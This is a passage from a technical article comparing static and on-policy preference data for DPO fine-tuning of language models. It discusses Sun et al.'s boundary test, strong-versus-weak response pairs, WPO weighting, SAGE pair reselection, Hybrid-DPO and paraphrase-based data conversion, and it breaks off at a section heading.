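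In the first round, Llama gained three times as much from its own responses as from static ones, while Zephyr gained more than twice as much from static responses as from its own. After a static round, training Zephyr on its own responses took it to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% for a second static round. The order made a large difference, as two rounds on its own responses left Zephyr at 19.2%, below what it reached after a single static round.

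The Phi-2 results are much weaker evidence. With 805 prompts and a win rate near 5%, the standard error is about 0.8 points, so the rise from 5.8% to 6.0% is within sampling error and the fall to 4.2% could be partly chance.

Zephyr may have needed static data partly because its own answers were short. When asked to fill the gap in "She was wearing a ____ dress", the starting model replied "Red". After a static round and an on-policy round, it gave ten suggestions with example sentences. Its average response more than doubled in length in the first static round, but grew by only about half when it trained on its own samples. The win rate adjusts for length, but fuller answers can be better, and a model can't learn to write them from comparisons between two short samples.

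### Diverse data first, better data later

Sun and colleagues explain these results with a two-stage hypothesis. In the "preference injection" stage, the policy rarely writes responses the labeller likes, so it needs diverse pairs to learn the labeller's preferences. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it already writes fairly good responses and needs high-quality pairs to improve. On this account, Llama was in the fine-tuning stage from the start, Phi-2 never left the injection stage, and Zephyr moved from the first stage to the second during its static round.

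To test whether diversity and quality matter separately from which model wrote the text, they also trained Zephyr on pairs written entirely by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These pairs are off-policy for Zephyr, but the two responses in each resemble each other, as in on-policy pairs, because they come from one model. The responses are also high quality, with a length-controlled win rate of 58.8% against UltraFeedback's chosen responses when judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

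| Pairs used to train Zephyr | Gain from the starting model (points) | Gain after a static round (points) |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Written by Llama | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Written by Zephyr | 5.6 | 12.5 |

When training began from the starting model, Llama's pairs and Zephyr's own pairs worked equally well, so using pairs closer to the policy had no visible benefit at that point. After a round of training on static data, Llama's pairs did much better than UltraFeedback's, which supports the claim that quality matters later. Zephyr's own pairs did best, but only after win rates were adjusted for length. Before the adjustment, Zephyr's and Llama's pairs both had a win rate of 37%.

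The case for diversity is weaker. Sun and colleagues measure diversity as the difference between the log-probabilities the model assigns to the two responses in a pair, which isn't the same as variety of content. The two responses in an UltraFeedback pair usually come from different models, and one is the best of four, so they probably also differ more in quality. That larger difference in quality could explain the large first-round gain just as well.

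Both rounds use all the UltraFeedback prompts, so a second static round appears to repeat the same pairs, which may partly explain why its gain is small. Repetition can't explain why Zephyr's own pairs became twice as useful after a static round.

### Comparing the responses with the policy's own

Sun and colleagues turn the hypothesis into a test, the boundary measurement algorithm, which chooses between a particular static dataset and the policy's own responses:

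1. Take a set of prompts from the static dataset and sample two responses to each from the current policy.
2. Have the preference model compare each of the policy's responses with each of the two static ones. This makes four comparisons per prompt.
3. Count the comparisons that the policy's responses win, $V_{\text{on}}$, and those that the static responses win, $V_{\text{off}}$.
4. If $V_{\text{off}}$ is larger, train on the static pairs. Otherwise, train on pairs sampled from the policy.

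With 2,000 prompts there are 8,000 comparisons. If the policy's responses win 3,200 of them, the score is 0.40, which was Zephyr's score at the start and favours static data. The paper's formula for this score puts $V_{\text{off}}$ in the numerator, but that must be a slip, because the reported values agree with the algorithm only if the score is the share of comparisons that the policy's responses win.

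The derivation starts from an ideal policy, whose probabilities rank responses in the same order as the labeller. It then compares how closely the current policy and the source of the static data match that order. A policy nearly always gives its own responses a higher probability than static ones, so its ranking matches the labeller's whenever the labeller prefers the policy's response. Sun and colleagues assume that the static source, whose probabilities nobody can calculate, gives the static responses the higher probability. The comparison then no longer depends on the probabilities, and the test only counts how often the labeller prefers each source's responses. It does not measure diversity, although the injection stage is supposed to depend on it.

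The test takes little compute. Sun and colleagues used 2,000 prompts and PairRM, which has only 0.4 billion parameters, and put the overhead at 3.2% of one training epoch on 61,135 pairs. That is roughly 2,000 divided by 61,135, so it looks like a ratio of prompt counts, not a measured running time. A large language-model judge would need more compute, but 500 prompts would often be enough, because the standard error would be at most 0.022, easily small enough to tell a score of 0.40 from 0.50.

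Sun and colleagues calculated the score for five models, each at the start, after a static round and after an on-policy round.

| Model | Score: start / after static / after on-policy | Better data for the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.62 / 0.66 / 0.69 | On-policy / on-policy / on-policy |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.40 / 0.66 / 0.58 | Static / on-policy / static |
| Phi-2 | 0.23 / 0.25 / 0.23 | Static / static / static |
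| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.35 / 0.47 / 0.38 | Static / static / static |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.22 / 0.26 / 0.24 | Static / static / static |

The score correctly predicted which data would work better in 14 of 15 cases, but that overstates the support for it. Nine of the cases come from Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia, whose win rates never reached 10%. Static data beat on-policy data in all nine, but by between 0.2 and 2.4 points, so most of the individual differences could be noise. Pythia also became slightly worse after its first round with either kind of data, and the test cannot identify cases where neither should be used.

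Llama and Zephyr provide the other six cases, and the score was right in five. The exception is Zephyr after an on-policy round. Its score of 0.58 pointed to more on-policy data, but static data then added 8.5 points and on-policy data only 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Zephyr's responses, which had a length-controlled win rate of 46% against the chosen static responses. The algorithm also counts wins over the rejected static responses, which are easier to beat. It makes sense to calculate the score against the chosen responses alone as well, and to treat anything between about 0.5 and 0.6 as inconclusive.

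A high score doesn't guarantee stable training either. When SLiC-HF, another preference loss, replaced DPO, Llama's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% in an on-policy round after a static one, despite a score of 0.66.

The score also depends on the labeller and the dataset, so a model can be in the injection stage for one dataset and the fine-tuning stage for another. UltraFeedback dates from 2023, and a recent instruction-tuned model will probably write better responses than most of those it contains, which would favour sampling. A dataset written by a stronger model could favour using the static data instead.

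### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

Some developers use pairs in which a model other than the one being trained wrote the chosen response and a weaker model wrote the rejected one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that the difference between two responses can improve a model even if both are worse than its own.

One experiment tested this with a deliberately trivial goal, changing the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9 headings. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, while DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81. With DPO, the model learned the direction of the difference and used far more headings than either response in the pairs.

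They then applied the idea to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. They used Qwen 2.5 3B's responses as chosen and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B's as rejected, without having a labeller compare them. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and GPT-4o's labels. When GPT-4o labelled the small models' pairs, it agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5% of them, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9.

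The chosen responses have to be sufficiently better than the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and found that results improved until the average gap in quality reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered little once it matched the policy's own, which qualifies Pan's finding that better chosen responses matter most. Two pairings made the policy worse, those that preferred the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to the 32-billion model's and to the 14-billion model's. In both runs, the chosen and rejected responses became less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that when even the rejected responses are much better than the policy's own, DPO teaches the policy to avoid good behaviour.

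*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, describes the same approach. For the reasoning model Olmo 3 Think, the developers paired responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from Qwen3 0.6B on 200,000 prompts. Further supervised fine-tuning on the 32B responses made the model worse, but they were still useful for DPO. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter version improved on 11 of 17 benchmarks, and its score on the AIME 2025 maths competition rose from 57.6 to 62.7. Its scores fell from 94.4 to 92.4 on MATH and from 77.9 to 75.9 on IFEval, which tests following precise instructions.

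A practical reason for this choice was that few open reasoning models were available to supply a varied pool of responses. For the non-reasoning Olmo 3 Instruct, the developers combined strong-against-weak pairs with pairs labelled by a language model, and report that the two kinds complemented each other. Olmo 3 Think was then trained with reinforcement learning on its own samples, which generally worked better starting from the DPO checkpoint than from the supervised one. That fits Sun's result for Zephyr, where on-policy data helped most after static data, although the second step for Olmo 3 Think was not DPO.

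These results don't show that strong-against-weak pairs are better than on-policy ones. The Olmo developers justify their strong-against-weak pairs by comparing them with imitating the same text. In the closest test among their main experiments, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, and reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. Only the chosen responses were on-policy, and the test didn't include a run with both responses sampled from the policy.

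Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that single-pair data can also fail. They took a dataset with responses from many models and labels from a language-model judge, then regenerated the responses with one larger and one smaller model. The original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the regenerated data lowered it by 0.1 points, averaged over several model pairs. Six other models also gained less from data generated by a pair of Qwen3 models than from the original data, and about half of them got worse.

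The likely cause is that DPO picks up the stronger model's style along with its quality, and using the same two models throughout makes style a reliable clue to the label. Suppose that the larger model uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its responses, and the smaller model uses it in a share $p_r$. Curci and colleagues show that the feature alone then identifies the chosen response with accuracy

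$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the shares are 80% and 30%, the accuracy is 75%, and collecting more pairs won't reduce it. In the experiments, policies learned to order the single-pair data much more accurately than the original data, but improved less on benchmarks.

Length was one such shortcut. The chosen response was longer in 82% of the pairs from Qwen models and 87% of those from Gemma models, against 55% in the original dataset. Pairs from OLMo models had no length bias and still did poorly, so length can't be the whole explanation. On maths problems, a simple classifier given only formatting features separated chosen from rejected responses well for one model pair (an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance) and perfectly for another. Curci and colleagues did not remove these features and retrain, so the evidence linking them to poor performance is indirect. The classifier is still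 worth adding to the label audit for any dataset with few sources, because it takes minutes to run.

Using more models helped somewhat. Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models and ranked the models by benchmark scores instead of using a judge. Three of four policies improved more than they had on single-pair data, and Gemma2-2B's average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. Mistral-7B didn't benefit, and the results stayed well below those from the original judged data. That dataset has different responses and different labels, so either could explain the remaining gap.

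## Keeping the static responses: prior fine-tuning, weighting and reselection

Developers who keep a static dataset can still change how DPO uses it without sampling from the policy. They can fine-tune the model on the chosen responses before DPO, weight the pairs by how likely the policy is to generate them, reselect pairs as the policy changes, or limit the reference model's influence when its ranking of a pair contradicts the label. None of these methods changes the text of the responses, so the choice of dataset matters just as much.

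### Fine-tuning on the chosen responses first

The simplest method is to start with supervised fine-tuning on only the chosen responses, then use the resulting model as both the starting policy and the reference model for DPO on the full pairs. Fine-tuning makes the chosen responses more likely. It often does the same for the rejected ones, because they answer the same prompts and tend to share a format. Both are then closer to what the policy would write when DPO begins.

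Fine-tuning also lowers the probability of responses missing from the data, which the DPO loss affects only indirectly. In the earlier example, the pairs contain only B and C, although A is the model's most likely response. Of the chosen responses, 62.5% are B and 37.5% are C. One gradient step of fine-tuning, with a step size of 1 on the scores, cuts A's probability from 60% to 38%, while DPO alone reduced it only to 59.3%.

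That helps if A is a poor response and does harm if A is a good one. DPO won't undo the harm, because it measures change from the fine-tuned model, not the original.

In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models for one epoch on UltraFeedback's chosen responses. The length-controlled win rate fell from 18.1% to 9.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Tülu 3 SFT, and from 27.2% to 13.4% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Fine-tuning instead on Magpie-Air, whose responses come from the stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, raised the Llama model's win rate from 18.1% to 23.0% but lowered Mistral's slightly, from 27.6% to 25.3%. The chosen responses are therefore worth comparing with the policy's own before fine-tuning, as Sun and colleagues do when choosing data for DPO.

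### DPO with and without the extra fine-tuning

Matrenok and colleagues mainly study a new loss for training on the scores of single responses, but they also ran DPO as a baseline in six settings. They used three kinds of pairs, one static and two sampled once from the starting model, each with and without prior fine-tuning. For each setting they tried nine combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ and picked the checkpoint that did best on validation prompts.

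The table shows the Magpie-Air results. The scores come from the reward model ArmoRM, adjusted for response length and multiplied by 1,000.

| Pairs used for DPO | Llama: no prior fine-tuning | Llama: prior fine-tuning | Mistral: no prior fine-tuning | Mistral: prior fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 151.8 | 164.8 | 159.8 | 163.3 |
| Static | 178.0 | 190.4 | 177.5 | 189.8 |
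| Own, best and worst of six | 170.6 | 190.3 | 177.7 | 185.6 |
| Own, random two of six | 171.6 | 192.2 | 179.5 | 187.9 |

Prior fine-tuning improved DPO in every row. Reduced mismatch between the static responses and the policy can't be the whole reason, because fine-tuning also raised scores by 8 to 21 points when DPO used the model's own samples, which are close to the policy with or without fine-tuning. The model probably also learned from the better answers in Magpie-Air.

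With static pairs, fine-tuning Llama before DPO raised its final score by 12.4 points, about as much as fine-tuning alone had added (13.0). The Mistral results are better evidence that reducing the mismatch helped. Fine-tuning alone added only 3.5 points, but it raised the score after DPO on static pairs by 12.3 points. When DPO used Mistral's own samples, prior fine-tuning raised the final scores by about 8 points.

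Without the length adjustment, prior fine-tuning added only 4 points for Llama with static pairs, which suggests that most of the adjusted gain came from relying less on long answers. ArmoRM both labelled the training pairs and scored the outputs, so the scores partly measure how well each run matched ArmoRM's preferences.

The benefit on Magpie-Air doesn't carry over to every dataset. Matrenok and colleagues found that most of the algorithms they tested on UltraFeedback did best with responses sampled from the model, and they attribute this to the low quality of the static responses.

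### A test on a vision-language model

In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried prior fine-tuning with a larger mismatch between the data and the model. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct on MMPR, a preference dataset that other researchers had gathered for a different model family, InternVL. One run used plain DPO. A second combined the DPO loss with a supervised loss on the chosen responses, and a third fine-tuned on the chosen responses before starting DPO.

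Plain DPO converged slowly. With the combined loss, progress was fast at first, slowed and then sped up again. Yu and colleagues interpret this as the model learning the data's format before its preferences. Fine-tuning before DPO gave the steadiest run, the lowest final loss and the highest reward accuracy (the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward).

Those measurements show that the model fitted the pairs more easily, but Yu and colleagues give no benchmark scores to show whether it also answered better. Matrenok and colleagues found that DPO's loss, margins and accuracy did not reliably predict the quality of generated answers. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, offline policies ordered pairs well but wrote worse responses than online policies. Yu and colleagues call their fine-tuned run an approximation of on-policy training, although the policy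 wrote none of the responses it was trained on.

When they tested the combined loss elsewhere, they did measure task performance, and the supervised term lowered it on most tasks. The term helped with counting, where the base model tended to answer before counting step by step. Imitating the chosen responses seems most useful when the model has a specific habit that the data can correct.

### Weighting pairs by how likely the policy is to write them

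Ordinary DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start, including pairs the policy would almost never produce. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, proposed weighted preference optimisation, which gives more weight to likelier pairs. They derive the weights from an imaginary way of collecting data:

1. Pick a prompt from the static dataset and sample two responses from the current policy.
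2. If those two responses form a pair in the dataset, keep them with the recorded label. Otherwise, throw them away.
3. Repeat this indefinitely and run DPO on what remains.

A real model would almost never reproduce a stored pair, but we can calculate how often it would. The pair $(y_w,y_l)$ appears in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. Multiplying each stored pair's loss by this product therefore has the same effect as collecting the data from the model, without sampling.

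Whole-response probabilities are too small and too variable to use directly. If one pair's two log-probabilities add up to −240 and another's to −340, the first pair gets $e^{100}$ times as much weight. Zhou and colleagues instead use each response's average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WPO}}=-\,w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

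$$w(x,y)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Training recalculates the weights from the current policy but treats them as constants when it computes the gradient. Averaging over tokens makes the method usable, but the weighting no longer exactly matches resampling. A 100-token response and a 200-token response with an average log-probability of −0.6 per token both get a weight of 0.55, although the policy is $e^{60}$ times less likely to write the longer one.

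A policy is also more certain on some prompts than on others, so even its own responses can receive low weights. Zhou and colleagues correct for this by dividing each token's probability by the average probability that a token sampled at that position would have:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\Big)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If the possible tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The second token, if chosen, then contributes 0.3 / 0.38 = 0.79 instead of its raw probability of 0.3. The paper calls this sampled alignment. The alternative, greedy alignment, divides by the probability of the most likely token.

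Here are two invented pairs. The policy is less certain on the second pair's prompt. The "typical" column is the average log of the denominator, which we assume is the same for both responses in a pair.

| Pair | Chosen, per token | Rejected, per token | Raw pair weight | Typical, per token | Aligned pair weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | −0.5 | $e^{-1.1}=0.33$ | −0.45 | $e^{-0.2}=0.82$ |
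| 2 | −1.4 | −1.1 | $e^{-2.5}=0.08$ | −0.90 | $e^{-0.7}=0.50$ |

Alignment reduces the ratio of the first pair's weight to the second's from 4 to 1.6, because most of the difference came from the policy's uncertainty on the second prompt. The aligned weights multiply the usual DPO weight, so at the start of training the pairs count for 0.41 and 0.25 instead of 0.50 each.

### What weighting can and can't do

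Weighting can't add a missing response such as A, because no stored pair contains it.

Weighting also reduces the effective amount of training data. A standard estimate of the effective number of pairs is $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of pair $i$. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs, half like the first pair above and half like the second, the effective number is 943 with the aligned weights and 732 with the raw weights. If the weights used whole-response probabilities, a handful of pairs could determine almost the entire update. WPO therefore imitates on-policy sampling only loosely, and a closer imitation would leave very little effective data.

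In the 2024 tests, Zhou and colleagues trained a supervised Mistral-7B model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, using five random seeds per method. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Training data and loss | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 26.0 |
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 20.6 | 28.2 |
| UltraFeedback, WPO | 24.4 | 33.8 |
| Mixed responses, DPO | 37.9 | 44.2 |
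| Mixed responses, WPO | 42.0 | 45.8 |

For the mixed data, Zhou and colleagues sampled five responses from the starting model, added one from GPT-4 Turbo, and had GPT-4 Turbo score all six. Weighting the static pairs added 3.8 and 5.6 points, while replacing them with the mixed data added about 16 points even with plain DPO. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the benchmark, which may have favoured the mixed data. Even so, they accept that weighting doesn't close the gap to on-policy training.

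The Mistral tests also support aligning the weights. Weighting without alignment reached 22.0%, greedy alignment 23.0% and sampled alignment 24.4%. These successive gains of 1.0 and 1.4 points are about as large as the variation between seeds, since sampled alignment had a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

Weighting by the rejected response alone generally worked about as well as full WPO, while weighting by the chosen response alone did worse than it and, in most settings, worse than plain DPO. This fits the earlier concern that pushing down an already improbable response mainly concentrates probability on outputs the policy already favours. WPO gives pairs with such responses less influence. If only some of a dataset's rejected responses are far from the policy's own writing, reducing their weight is easy to try, since DPO already computes the probabilities needed.

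### Reselecting pairs as the policy changes

Developers can also select pairs during training. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, found that a pair's usefulness changes so much during training that a selection made beforehand becomes outdated. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 4,134 pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions and ranked all the pairs after 50, 150 and 250 steps. The rank correlation between early and late checkpoints was below 0.5, where 1 means an unchanged order.

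Their usefulness score compares the strength of the correction with the local curvature, which is how quickly that correction changes as the margin moves. Let $m$ be the pair's margin and $p=\sigma(m)$ the probability that the policy gives to the recorded label. The gradient with respect to the margin has size $1-p$, and the curvature is $p(1-p)$. The score is

$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)+\epsilon}\;\approx\;\frac{1-p}{p}\;=\;e^{-m}$$

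where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A margin of −2 gives a score of 7.4, a margin of 0 gives 1, and a margin of 2 gives 0.14. Wu and colleagues describe the highest-scoring pairs as stable confident errors, in which the policy is clearly wrong and a correction is unlikely to overshoot.

The score always falls as $p$ rises, so when calculated from a single margin it ranks pairs in the same order as the ordinary loss. The curvature term affects the order only in the version used for training, which scores each response separately, adds the two scores and divides by the total number of tokens. At the start of training, every implicit reward is zero, so this version ranks the shortest pairs highest.

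Wu and colleagues built their selection method, SAGE, around this score:

1. A language-model judge rates how clearly the chosen solution is better and how good the rejected one is. These ratings sort the pairs into easy, medium and hard groups.
2. SAGE divides the dataset into separate pools, with more easy pairs in the early pools and more hard ones later.
3. At each stage of training, it takes the next pool and scores its pairs with the current policy.
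4. It trains on the highest-scoring pairs and skips the rest. Keeping 40% to 60% worked well.

SAGE saves computation by rescoring only one pool at a time, but a pair that scores low doesn't return in a later pool, even if it would have become useful. The method therefore only partly accounts for the changes in rank that motivated it.

The table gives average scores on eight maths benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | All pairs | Random subset | SAGE |
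|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.5 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.1 | 46.0 | 43.9 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1 | 56.6 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.8 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 71.8 |

SAGE did best at every size, but most of these figures come from single runs, and two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems. At 7 billion parameters, SAGE leads training on all pairs by 2.4 points across all eight benchmarks, but by only 0.9 without those two. The most reliable result is for the smallest model, where SAGE averaged 37.3 over five seeds and training on all pairs averaged 36.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.6.

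In single runs with the same model, selecting the pairs with the highest current loss scored 36.3, so part of the benefit probably comes from any selection that follows the policy. Filtering by log-probability, the baseline most similar to WPO, scored 34.6, lower than a random subset. This is a reason not to simply keep the most likely pairs, although a filter that discards pairs is cruder than WPO's weights.

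The SAGE runs used noise-contrastive alignment, a different preference loss that treats each response as a separate classification problem, so it is a reasonable but untested guess that SAGE would also help DPO. SAGE didn't save time either, because scoring the pairs took about as long as the skipped updates would have. SAGE itself generates no responses, but before training, Wu and colleagues had added new rejected solutions from another model to 2,475 of the pairs.

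The maths setting probably suits SAGE, since the final answers make the labels fairly reliable. In chat data, a pair that the policy keeps getting wrong may be mislabelled, and SAGE could concentrate training on such pairs unless a label check like Djuhera and colleagues' removes them first.

### When the reference model disagrees with the label

DPO's gradient on a pair can also shrink while the policy still prefers the rejected response. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. The DPO margin is $\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\Delta_\theta$ is the policy's log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference model. If $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is very negative, the margin can be positive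 even though $\Delta_\theta$ is still negative.

Their correction, Hybrid-DPO, treats the reference model as neutral on such pairs by using the margin

$$\beta\big(\Delta_\theta-\max\{0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}\}\big)$$

The method changes nothing when the reference model already prefers the chosen response. It shares the abbreviation HyPO with Song and colleagues' unrelated method, which samples from the policy.

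In the pair used as an example at the start, $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ was −9 and $\Delta_\theta$ had reached −4. Ordinary DPO gave a margin of 0.5 and a weight of 0.38. With the correction, the margin is −0.4 and the weight is 0.60, so training continues to update strongly on this pair.

Yuan and colleagues found that even a reference model with its own preference training gave the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs. Length explains some of these cases, since longer responses have lower total log-probabilities. The correction therefore gives extra weight to many pairs whose chosen response is longer, which could encourage long answers.

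The full method raised length-controlled win rates above DPO's by 3.8 to 10.4 points across four Mistral and Llama models. Besides the one-line change, it used a stronger reference model, which must be trained first, and required a larger margin on every pair. For the two Llama models, the full method gained an average of 8.9 points over DPO across adjusted and unadjusted win rates. Without the two additions, the gain was about 4.7 points, which is the better estimate of the one-line change's effect. In a direct comparison with otherwise identical training, the corrected model won 55.9% of the time, and training took about as long.

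Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can amplify label noise. If the reference model prefers the rejected response because the label is wrong, ordinary DPO's updates shrink early, while the corrected loss keeps pushing the policy towards the worse answer. Pairs in which the reference model and an independent reward model both favour the rejected response are good candidates for removal before training.

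## Paraphrasing static pairs with the model being trained

In paraphrase conversion, the policy rewrites both responses in each pair in its own words, and the rewrites keep the original preference label. Weighting and reselection, by contrast, leave the wording of the responses unchanged. Paraphrasing aims to produce text close to the policy's own writing without paying for new labels. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) proposed this for DPO in *Beyond Online Sampling*, calling it Dynamic Data Transformation (DDT).

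### The procedure

DDT needs a labelled static dataset and a policy that can follow a rewriting instruction, $z$.

1. Give the policy the prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ and the instruction, and sample a rewrite $y'_w$ at a temperature of 0.1.
2. Do the same with the rejected response $y_l$ in a separate call, to get $y'_l$. The policy never sees the two responses together, and the instruction doesn't mention the label.
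3. Label $y'_w$ as chosen and $y'_l$ as rejected.
4. Train on the new pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.
5. For another round, have the updated policy rewrite the static dataset again, and repeat.

In symbols, the rewrites are samples from

$$y'_w\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_w,z),\qquad y'_l\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_l,z)$$

The policy's instruction for chat data is to keep the response's quality, intent and meaning. For maths, the instruction is to write an answer with the same result and reasoning in the policy's own style, ending in a fixed phrase that lets a program find the final number.

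A temperature of 0.1 makes the rewriting almost deterministic. If three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, sampling at this temperature picks the first 99.4% of the time. The rewrite is therefore less likely to stray from the original, but rewriting a response several times would give much the same text.

DDT generates only two rewrites per pair, and Zhang and colleagues claim that this makes it about four times as fast as sampling maths pairs from scratch.

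### One maths pair

Suppose the prompt is "A shop sells pencils in packs of 12. Maya buys 5 packs and gives away 17 pencils. How many does she have left?" The chosen response is a correct solution from the static dataset, and the rejected response is a wrong answer that the policy wrote earlier. This example is invented, but Zhang and colleagues built their maths pairs from the same two sources.

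| | Before conversion | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 12 · 5 = 60; 60 − 17 = 43. The answer is: 43 | Let's start with how many pencils Maya bought. Five packs of 12 make 60 pencils. She gives away 17, so she has 60 − 17 = 43 left. The answer is: 43 |
| Rejected | Maya buys 12 + 5 = 17 pencils and gives away 17, so she has none left. The answer is: 0 | Let's start with how many pencils Maya bought. Adding 12 and 5 gives 17 pencils. She gives away 17, so she has 17 − 17 = 0 left. The answer is: 0 |

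Before conversion, the chosen response is a row of equations and the rejected one is prose. DPO could lower its loss on many such pairs by making the policy write fewer sentences, even if the policy's arithmetic didn't improve. Curci and colleagues found this problem in pairs from one strong and one weak model, where style alone was enough to identify the chosen response.

After conversion, both responses open with the same sentence. The policy assigns that sentence the same probability in both responses, as does the reference model, so it cancels out of the DPO margin. The responses first differ where one multiplies and the other adds, which is the mistake that training should correct.

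The rejected response was already the policy's own text, so rewriting it doesn't make it more on-policy, but it puts both responses through the same process, which removes much of the difference in style. Zhang and colleagues don't test how much of DDT's benefit comes from removing that difference.

The conversion can also fail if the policy corrects the mistake while rewriting the rejected solution and gets 43. The pair then contains two correct solutions, and DPO lowers the probability of one of them.

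### What a paraphrase can make more likely

Zhang and colleagues assume that a text's style mostly determines whether it looks like the policy's own, and that its content mostly determines its reward. If both assumptions hold, a rewrite in the policy's style is nearly on-policy and the original label remains valid.

The first part is doubtful because the policy writes each paraphrase with the original in its context. Training and deployment use only the prompt, so a response is on-policy only if it is a typical sample from $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$. A policy can easily copy an unusual phrase or an unfamiliar trick from the original, but give the same words a very low probability without it. If a policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, all correct solutions together have a probability of 0.1%, however they are worded.

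Zhang and colleagues state that static responses have a low log-probability under the policy, but they don't report log-probabilities for the static responses or the rewrites. It is therefore unclear from their experiments whether DDT makes the data more on-policy.

The best measurements come from work on supervised fine-tuning. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had two models attempt each of about 48,000 maths problems ten times. Where at least one attempt was correct, they replaced the dataset's solution with the model's own. Where all ten failed, they showed the model the dataset's solution and asked it to solve the problem again in its own way. The table gives the average log-probability of the solutions before and after replacement. The values appear to be totals over whole solutions, so length affects them too.

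| Model | Model solved the problem unaided: dataset → own solution | Model needed the solution: dataset → rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −184 → −83 | −281 → −259 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −193 → −128 | −342 → −303 |

Rewriting raised the log-probability by 21 and 38, compared with 101 and 65 for the models' own solutions. Part of the difference comes from difficulty, because the models rewrote solutions only for problems they had failed ten times. Paraphrases might get closer to the models' own solutions on easier problems. Even so, these figures are poor support for treating rewritten data as equivalent to sampled data.

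An earlier experiment compared solutions that GPT-4 had paraphrased with solutions it had written itself. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on sets of 1,000 GSM8K solutions and tested it on GSM8K. Accuracy was 43.4% with solutions by people and 50.6% when GPT-4 rewrote those solutions in detailed steps. It was 57.4% when GPT-4 wrote step-by-step solutions from the question alone, although the two sets of GPT-4 solutions were similar in length. On algebra problems from the MATH dataset, the corresponding figures were 20.6%, 22.3% and 23.9%.

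Rewriting therefore gave some, but not all, of the benefit of freshly written text. GPT-4 was not the model being trained, and the experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it supports the general point about conditioning on an original more than any particular prediction for DPO.

If the policy almost never solves a problem, sampling won't supply a correct chosen response, but a static dataset can. A paraphrase can put that response into the policy's usual wording while keeping the steps the policy is unlikely to generate, which can be the valuable ones. Conversion is therefore more attractive for hard problems with known solutions, provided the policy can rewrite the solution without introducing errors.

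### Results after one round

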